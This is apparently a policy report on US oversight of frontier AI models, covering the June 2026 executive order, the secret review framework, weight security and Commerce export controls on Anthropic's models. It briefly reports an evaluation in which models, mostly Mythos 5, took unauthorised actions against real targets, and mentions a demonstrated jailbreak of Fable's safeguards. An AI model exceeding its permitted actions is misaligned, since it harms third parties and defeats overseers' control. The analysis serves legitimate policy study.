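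The press had reported a similar incident in April, in which an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group included a contractor for Anthropic and drew on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic's statement, quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), mentioned a third-party vendor environment but did not name the vendor.

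The two accounts probably describe the same incident. Both involve a vendor and the same model in the same month, and the story broke about two weeks after 7 April. But neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web connects them.

Anthropic could shut the group out quickly once it learned of the problem, because the group had only remote access. But it learned from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring. Anthropic also had a wider gap from May 2025 to April 2026 on its feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges without the biological classifiers. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

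Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. Both summaries of the report describe the closed route and the transcript search, but neither mentions new vetting rules for vendors' staff.

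The breach also affected the argument over wider access. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* cites the breach as a reason for closer scrutiny, while officials were opposing Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations.

Even an outside evaluator that doesn't hold the weights can cause trouble, because it controls the computers on which a model acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without cyber safeguards. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and better protection of the weights would not have prevented any of them.

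### Government systems

Some Anthropic models already run inside classified networks. In February, the company offered Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. This version of Claude is trained for national security work and is less likely to refuse such requests. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from accredited networks, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did.

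The most capable Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary commercial model, so the arrangement is not evidence that any agency runs Mythos this way. But it shows how a model can be deployed on a classified network without an agency holding the weights directly, since Amazon operates the cloud.

The June order deals with access before release. Its voluntary review would let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on:

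- confidentiality and nondisclosure
- cybersecurity
- insider risk
- intellectual property
- use of the model.

The order leaves the question of what is appropriate to the framework. Some of these terms matter even if officials never receive the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can reveal a valuable training technique in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

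A developer could not sue under the order if an agency mishandled its model, because the order creates no enforceable rights. The developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

The government has not published the framework, so its handling rules are known only from people who attended or heard about White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework would limit which employees can access a model during the review. It would also require high-security storage and detailed logs of who gains access. Axios does not specify whose employees. Limits on government staff would fit the order's concern with insider risk, while limits on a developer's staff would give officials a say in how the company runs its laboratory before a release.

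It is also unclear from public information whether agencies ever receive weights. The order refers only to "access", and uses the same word for helping rural hospitals and community banks obtain covered models, which presumably means using a service. But the reported rule on storage suggests that agencies may receive a copy. The National Security Agency also has a reason to want one, because its tests are classified and a developer could read them if they were sent to its ordinary servers. A copy in a classified cloud would avoid that problem.

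The answer would also affect what happens after the 30 days, a question the order does not address. A developer can switch off remote access, but if an agency has the weights, someone has to delete every copy, including backups, and the developer needs some evidence of the deletion. Access logs would help only if they recorded copying as well as use, and someone independent read them. Anthropic's experience with its feedback platforms shows how one wrong setting can leave such a record empty.

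The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed who had access to the document among the things outsiders did not know. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish its custody rules and keep its assessment methods classified, since a deadline for deleting weights would tell an adversary very little about how the agency tests models.

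### How secure is secure enough?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It defines five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker than the last. A summary of the same title by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking. The report estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

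Anthropic describes its protection as ASL-3, the stricter of two tiers in its February report. Anthropic does not rate its protection on RAND's scale, so the comparison below is approximate.

| RAND level | Attackers the holder should withstand | Attackers within Anthropic's stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Yes |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Most criminal groups; insiders only if they lack access to systems that process weights |
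| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | No, if the state specifically targets Anthropic |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies | No |

Anthropic therefore says it aims for something between SL2 and SL3, which is a stated goal, not the result of an outside test. It adds that no frontier developer can yet withstand the most capable states. This is one company's judgement of its rivals, but it is plausible given how demanding SL5 is. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, which suggests its backers do not expect companies to get there quickly on their own.

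In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run models in some of them soon, although it had put little effort into their physical security. It had also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a specific set of weights. This check could reveal that an intruder had altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one. The company aims to harden its systems more broadly by July 2027, but says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

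The framework's reported "high-security environments" could mean almost any of the upper levels. A classified facility may well protect weights from a foreign state better than a company can. But transferring the weights to the government gives thieves one more place to attack unless the developer deletes its own copy, which it is unlikely to do shortly before a release.

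## What does the June 2026 executive order authorise?

Section 3 of the June order is the main public text that supports US agencies' requests to see a restricted frontier model before its developer's first customers do. In it, President Trump directed officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to agree with developers on a voluntary procedure for early access. He had called off a first signing in May, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that the order could slow American companies down. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the drafters then cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Licensing was under discussion at the time, and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested that the government vet new models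 before release, as it does drugs.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and a threshold for cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was dangerous solely for its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives a developer no right to see its own model's score.

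The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination, but the wording leaves some doubt about which one. Under clause (a), the three officials must "determine the threshold" for designating a model, and the Director makes "such a determination". On a strict reading, the Director sets the threshold and nobody has an express power to apply it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the more natural view that the Director does both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch an error.

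Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. Officials were to design it "with AI developers", who would then be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

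All of these are optional for the developer. The last is also the vaguest, because the order does not specify which office makes the government's share of the choice and sets no criteria beyond two broad aims, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The bank that wants to check its payment software would fit the second aim. If Anthropic wanted to admit the bank and officials objected, the order would not settle the disagreement. Anthropic could presumably go ahead, since it controls the model and nothing in section 3 takes that control away.

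Under clause (c), nobody may read the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The table sets out the part that section 3 gives each office. "Advises" means that the officials in charge must consult it.

| Office or party | Benchmark and framework | Covered-model determination |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Treasury | Designs | No named part |
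| Secretary of Defense ("Secretary of War" in the order), through the NSA Director | Designs | The NSA Director decides; other Defense officials advise where appropriate |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Designs | The CISA director advises |
| White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director | Advises | The National Cyber Director advises |
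| Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Advises | Advises |
| Secretary of Commerce, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Advises | No named part |
| Other agencies | Coordinate where appropriate | No named part |
| AI developers | Help design the framework, but not the benchmark | May receive the assessments |

The order gives Commerce a surprisingly small role. NIST, which is part of Commerce, only advises on a test that an intelligence agency runs, even though it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

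### A release under the order

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to the bank and a few other partners on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to everyone on 1 May. If it used every step in section 3, the dates might look like this:

| Date | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Nothing; the developer chooses when to ask |
| 25 January | The NSA Director determines that it is | No deadline for an answer |
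| 30 January | The government's access begins | At most 30 days before the planned partner release |
| 1 March | The bank and other partners get the model | Nothing; the developer's plan sets the date |
| 1 May | Public release | Nothing; section 3 has no step for it |

The public would get this model 91 days after the government did, and the developer would still have followed the order exactly, because the 30 days end when the partners receive the model. The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, the first to receive the model.

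Press reports have often described the period differently. For instance, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that developers have up to 30 days to submit models "prior to their public release". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that this is wrong unless "the public" means the trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. The developer in the example could release the model to everyone on 2 March, postpone its public release until 2028, or cancel it, all without departing from section 3.

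The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which partners receive the model, so it does not specify the period for a developer that skips the partner stage. Officials would probably ask for the 30 days before public release instead, but the order does not describe that arrangement.

The order also has no provision for what happens after a bad test result. If NSA testers found on 20 February that the model could break into a common type of hospital server, officials could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but Section 3 gives them no power to extend the review or block the release. De Mooy notes that when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, nobody outside knew when the review period had started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government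 cites a specific legal power to stop it. Under the current order, the developer may already release the model, at least on paper.

### Where the authority comes from

Trump issued the order under the authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a standard formula, and cited no statute that compels developers to do anything. Under that authority, a president can tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have. He can have the NSA build a test and classify it, and send Treasury officials to negotiate with OpenAI. He can also revoke or rewrite the order at any time.

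The president cannot use an executive order alone to make a developer hand over a model, fine one that refuses, or require official permission for a release. Those steps need authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it held that President Truman could not seize private steel mills by executive order during the Korean War. The chokepoint essay in Just Security predicts that courts would quickly stop a permit system for AI models that had no plausible basis in statute.

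A president therefore needs a statute to compel developers. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The Act is still in force, but the June order does not invoke it. De Mooy names the Act as the way the government might force companies to take part in reviews.

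Clause (c) protects developers less than it seems to. It sets out how to interpret section 3, but it does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Commerce imposed such a requirement with the June directive, ten days after Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of clause (c), and they are hard to reconcile with the policy the clause expresses. But Commerce was not relying on section 3, so the legality of the June directive depends on export control law.

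The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue if officials kept their access for 40 days instead of 30, nor could the bank if officials removed it from a list of partners. The wording covers claims against "any other person" as well as the government, so the bank could not use the order against Anthropic either.

### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names those three, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that took part and so know the details. Forlini adds that some smaller companies attended.

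Accounts of that meeting differ on what it settled. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the companies agreed to the arrangement. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Forlini could not establish whether the companies had seen a final text or a draft. The companies may have raised no objection and signed nothing, which would explain the first two accounts.

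Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials, rather than a single office, review the models under rules for handling them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones. Officials learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

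If that account is right, the framework's definition differs from the order's in two ways. The order sets a cyber threshold and doesn't distinguish between closed and open models. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, and its reference to national security risks could cover biological weapons or other dangers unrelated to hacking. Officials can probably exclude open models, since nobody has a right to take part in a voluntary programme, and they can probably review models for other risks, since a developer can agree to more than the order asks for. But someone who read only the order would misunderstand which models the government reviews.

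The framework also reportedly says that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". That wording does not cover the weeks before a release. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some expected being excluded to spare them a regulatory obstacle, while others feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

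Nolan observes that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This is a weak objection to the exclusion, because those companies would be unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA. The exclusion would be a more serious problem if an American developer planned to publish the weights of a very capable model. Because nobody can recall published weights, an early review would be worth more for an open model than for a closed one.

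### Why officials kept it secret

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and observers had expected to see at least some of the framework's details. When asked about this, the White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The reply does little to explain the refusal, but it suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order does not require publication, so the officials did not violate it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling".

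If the text is unclassified, someone could request a copy from Treasury or CISA under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies might refuse under the exemptions for confidential business information or internal deliberations, and a lawsuit over the refusal could take years.

Several groups have asked the administration to disclose its policy. On 3 August five Democratic senators requested an unclassified account of how it limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that customers may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can interrupt access to American ones. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold,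 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports a further attempt by Democrats on 6 October.

No official text of the framework has come to light since then, and no amendment to the June order. The administration has taken several other steps on AI, which are easy to confuse with the framework:

- The White House accord of 29 September is a separate agreement. The dates that officials and companies set on 3 December, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), all concern the accord.
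- An executive order of the same day tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), agencies need not revisit earlier presidential actions, so the June order keeps its wording.
- On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a report due in 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027. The announcement, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes it, does not change the framework.

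### Useful, weak or dangerous?

The case for these reviews is that the government can test for things a developer cannot. The NSA knows which systems foreign states attack and how, and it can check a model against methods it would never describe to a company. The Congressional Research Service says reviews could detect vulnerabilities and possible abuse earlier, and bring closer security collaboration for the companies that take part. De Mooy criticises the secrecy but accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* quotes him calling the process "productive", though he had good reason to speak well of the officials reviewing his product. Reviews also carry some risk for participants,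 since officials may ask probing questions about architecture and training data, and a government store of such details would attract spies.

Some critics think the order is too weak. The earlier Just Security essay on the "right map" praises the benchmark because whether a model can exploit a given software flaw is a relatively objective question, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's help with a biological weapon. But the essay objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that declines to take part or later withdraws. Under the order's text, a developer could indeed ignore every clause of section 3 without breaking the law.

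The essay overstates how far the order has solved the problem of measurement. AISI's Zero Energy test showed that even a clear cyber result can need several caveats. Officials also have to decide how many successes, on which targets and at what cost, should make a model "covered". Outsiders can't judge whether that threshold is sensible, because both it and the test are classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that reviews of drugs and vehicles, by contrast, involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can later examine. As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that government-funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they would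 not depend on the developers for money.

The chokepoint essay in Just Security draws a more worrying conclusion from the same voluntary wording. Because the partner stage has no limit, the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among themselves and a few favoured organisations indefinitely. Large developers might welcome this because it would give them official standing that smaller rivals lack. The essay cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early.

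This reading of the text is correct, but section 3 gives officials no means to hold a model back against the developer's wishes. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June at the government's request and ended with a general release on 9 July. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept Mythos from the general public since April, two months before the order. Long private access therefore already exists for the less restricted versions, but Anthropic chose to start it itself.

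Other critics say the framework is not really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes a licensing system in all but name, in which companies comply because they saw what Commerce did to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument in June, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has also called it de facto licensing. The charge carries some weight because critics with such different politics agree on it. But it rests on the June directive and the request to OpenAI, both of which came before officials had finished the framework. Those events show that the administration was willing to apply pressure, but section 3 still gives it no legal power, and the order allows a developer to refuse a review.

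No developer is publicly known to have refused one since August. According to CBS News, neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose who took part, so a refusal could easily go unnoticed unless the government retaliated.

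## Can export controls decide who uses a model?

For 18 days in June 2026, export controls decided who could use two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The department relaxed the requirement on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June. It is much less certain whether the law allowed any of this. Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that pass from one country or person to another. A customer who prompts Claude from Toronto receives an answer, but the model stays on the server.

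### The three letters

The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, three days after the company had released the two models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed it. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transfers for which Anthropic now needed a licence:

- sending or taking either model out of the United States
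- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

Lawyers call the last of these a deemed export, because the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered Anthropic employees on work visas. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, and the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter.

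The directive did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, so it shut both models for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The technical explanation is probably sufficient for Fable, since an email address and a payment card do not establish anyone's citizenship. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations, which Anthropic could have sorted more easily. But American banks, for example, employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to block their access that same evening.

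Lutnick's letter did not give details of the danger. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an administration official who said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a similar account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

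Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the demonstration had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, partly because a method that found only minor flaws in one demonstration might find worse ones in another.

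The second letter went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes its main provision, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign-national employees, or Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. The annex covered more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Because Lutnick exempted foreign employees, these customers did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

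Fable, the version with the cyber safeguards, stayed unavailable for four days while approved organisations could use the version without them. This makes some sense if officials trusted those organisations more than they trusted Anthropic's filters. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a product ends up with someone other than its intended recipient. Officials could judge that risk for a named power company, but they could hardly judge it for the general public.

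The third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and tell the government about them, report any malicious use of Fable or Mythos, and work out with officials how to release its models, including later ones. The restriction on two models thus gave Commerce a say over models that Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

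### Why Mythos Preview stayed available

The June directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that its other models would not be affected. Mythos Preview was an earlier product, which Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations through Project Glasswing. Cisco and Dragos could therefore keep using it without a licence.

The wording does not explain why ENISA lost its place. If the directive did not cover Preview, Anthropic was free to supply it to a European agency. The company may have feared another letter, or it may have intended to give ENISA one of the newer models. Constantin concludes that Anthropic was deciding case by case on matters the directive left open.

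The case for such a broad directive is also weaker because Commerce did not restrict Preview, which could find thousands of software flaws. Vetting does not explain the different treatment, since the users of both Preview and Mythos 5 were vetted organisations.

### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls start from a published list. A company looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing, can instead send one company an is-informed letter telling it that the exports described in the letter now need a licence. The company's competitors can go on selling similar products. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China because they take effect at once, without public rulemaking.

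Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the June directive. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that section, Commerce must control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore approved the use of is-informed letters.

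But section 4817 applies only to technology that the government has first identified through a process set out in the same section. Several departments take part, including Defense, State and Energy. They must consider whether foreign countries are also developing the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States. The process must also include a period for public comment. Commerce could cite BIS's 2018 request for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that notice covered AI in very broad terms, and a request for comments is not a finding that a particular kind of model is essential to national security.

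The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS administers. It allows an is-informed letter when there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This ground does not depend on the identification process, so Commerce could still rely on it if a court rejected the first. But it covers only an "item subject to the EAR", so Commerce must first show that the model is one.

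Anthropic was also unlikely to get a licence under the regulation, so negotiating with Lutnick was a much more realistic option. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and each must include everything the applicant knows about the military-intelligence user or use. Anthropic would have had nothing relevant to report about ordinary users, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable to tidy a spreadsheet.

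### Who had to agree

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. S&P Global (2026) reports his explanation that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

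Kessler's explanation covers the review of licences and letters, but not whether the government had completed the earlier process in section 4817, in which several departments identify the technology that Commerce may control. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick about this in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked on what basis Commerce could bypass the interagency and public notice requirements if it had not met them. The statute does contain these requirements, though the members cited the wrong paragraph.

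They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in Commerce. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders cannot judge whether Fable was unusually dangerous or just the model someone had complained about.

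Kessler added that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. This strongly supports critics who doubt that the order's reviews are voluntary. The order lets a developer refuse, but the head of BIS was warning that his office might respond to a refusal with export controls.

### Is a model "technology"?

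Export law uses "technology" in a special sense. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statute's definition, which covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) say "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint for a missile engine is a simple example, because it shows how to make a controlled item.

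Model weights fit the definition fairly well, because nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list, under the number 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, though Mayer Brown describes this more cautiously as a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, no listed control on Mythos's weights was in force when Lutnick wrote his letter.

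The June directive named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The directive did not identify the item for which Mythos was necessary. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology dates from 1996 or earlier, long before it could have referred to AI models.

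A model's answers might also count as technology. If Fable gave a user abroad detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions would be information needed to develop a controlled item, and it would matter little that a machine had written them. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the directive did not mention individual answers, and that Commerce was trying to control answers that did not yet exist. This is a sound criticism of the directive, but Commerce could write a new one that avoids it.

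Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt because it was already public. The EAR exclude widely disseminated software, and the Harvard essay treats this as a plausible defense. A court could well answer that Anthropic had disseminated only access to Fable, not the software. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that its users never receive the model.

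### Is remote access a release?

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the relevant definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained then that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. For example, a visitor who walks past a machine on a factory tour has not necessarily learned how to build it. Similarly, someone who prompts Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

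BIS had also published three opinions on cloud computing:

- In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
- In 2011 it advised that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT administrators who maintained its systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).
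- In 2014 it considered customers abroad who used software on a US server without downloading it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concludes that there was no export of software, even when the users were foreign governments and the software was controlled encryption.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's situation, because the provider supplied the software as well as the computers. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. BIS had told cloud providers that they did not need such controls.

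Commerce's best reply is that a frontier model differs from an ordinary cloud service. In 2009 the customers brought their own data and ran set programs, and the provider could not see what they were doing. Anthropic supplies skill as well as computing power, so a user who could not write an exploit might get one from the model. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and wrote in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context".

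That last remark supports Commerce's case for treating particular answers as exports. If Fable sends controlled technical information to Toronto, Commerce can plausibly call that an export. To justify a ban on all access, Commerce would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, which is the factual question the two sides disputed.

Commerce could also argue that if enough of a model's answers can be used to reproduce much of the model, a process called distillation, then access to those answers amounts to a release of the model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using distillation to copy its models' abilities.

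The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison works well for foreign nationals inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would do better to rely on the 2014 opinion, since they download no software.

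Distillation also takes thousands of transcripts and produces only an imitation of the model. The argument could support limits on suspicious bulk use, but it gives little reason to think that one engineer's question about a database releases Fable to Canada.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it doubted that existing law covered such access. Commerce thus has a respectable argument that export controls cover certain answers a model gives, but a weak one that they cover access in general.

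### Can a military-intelligence rule cover every foreign person?

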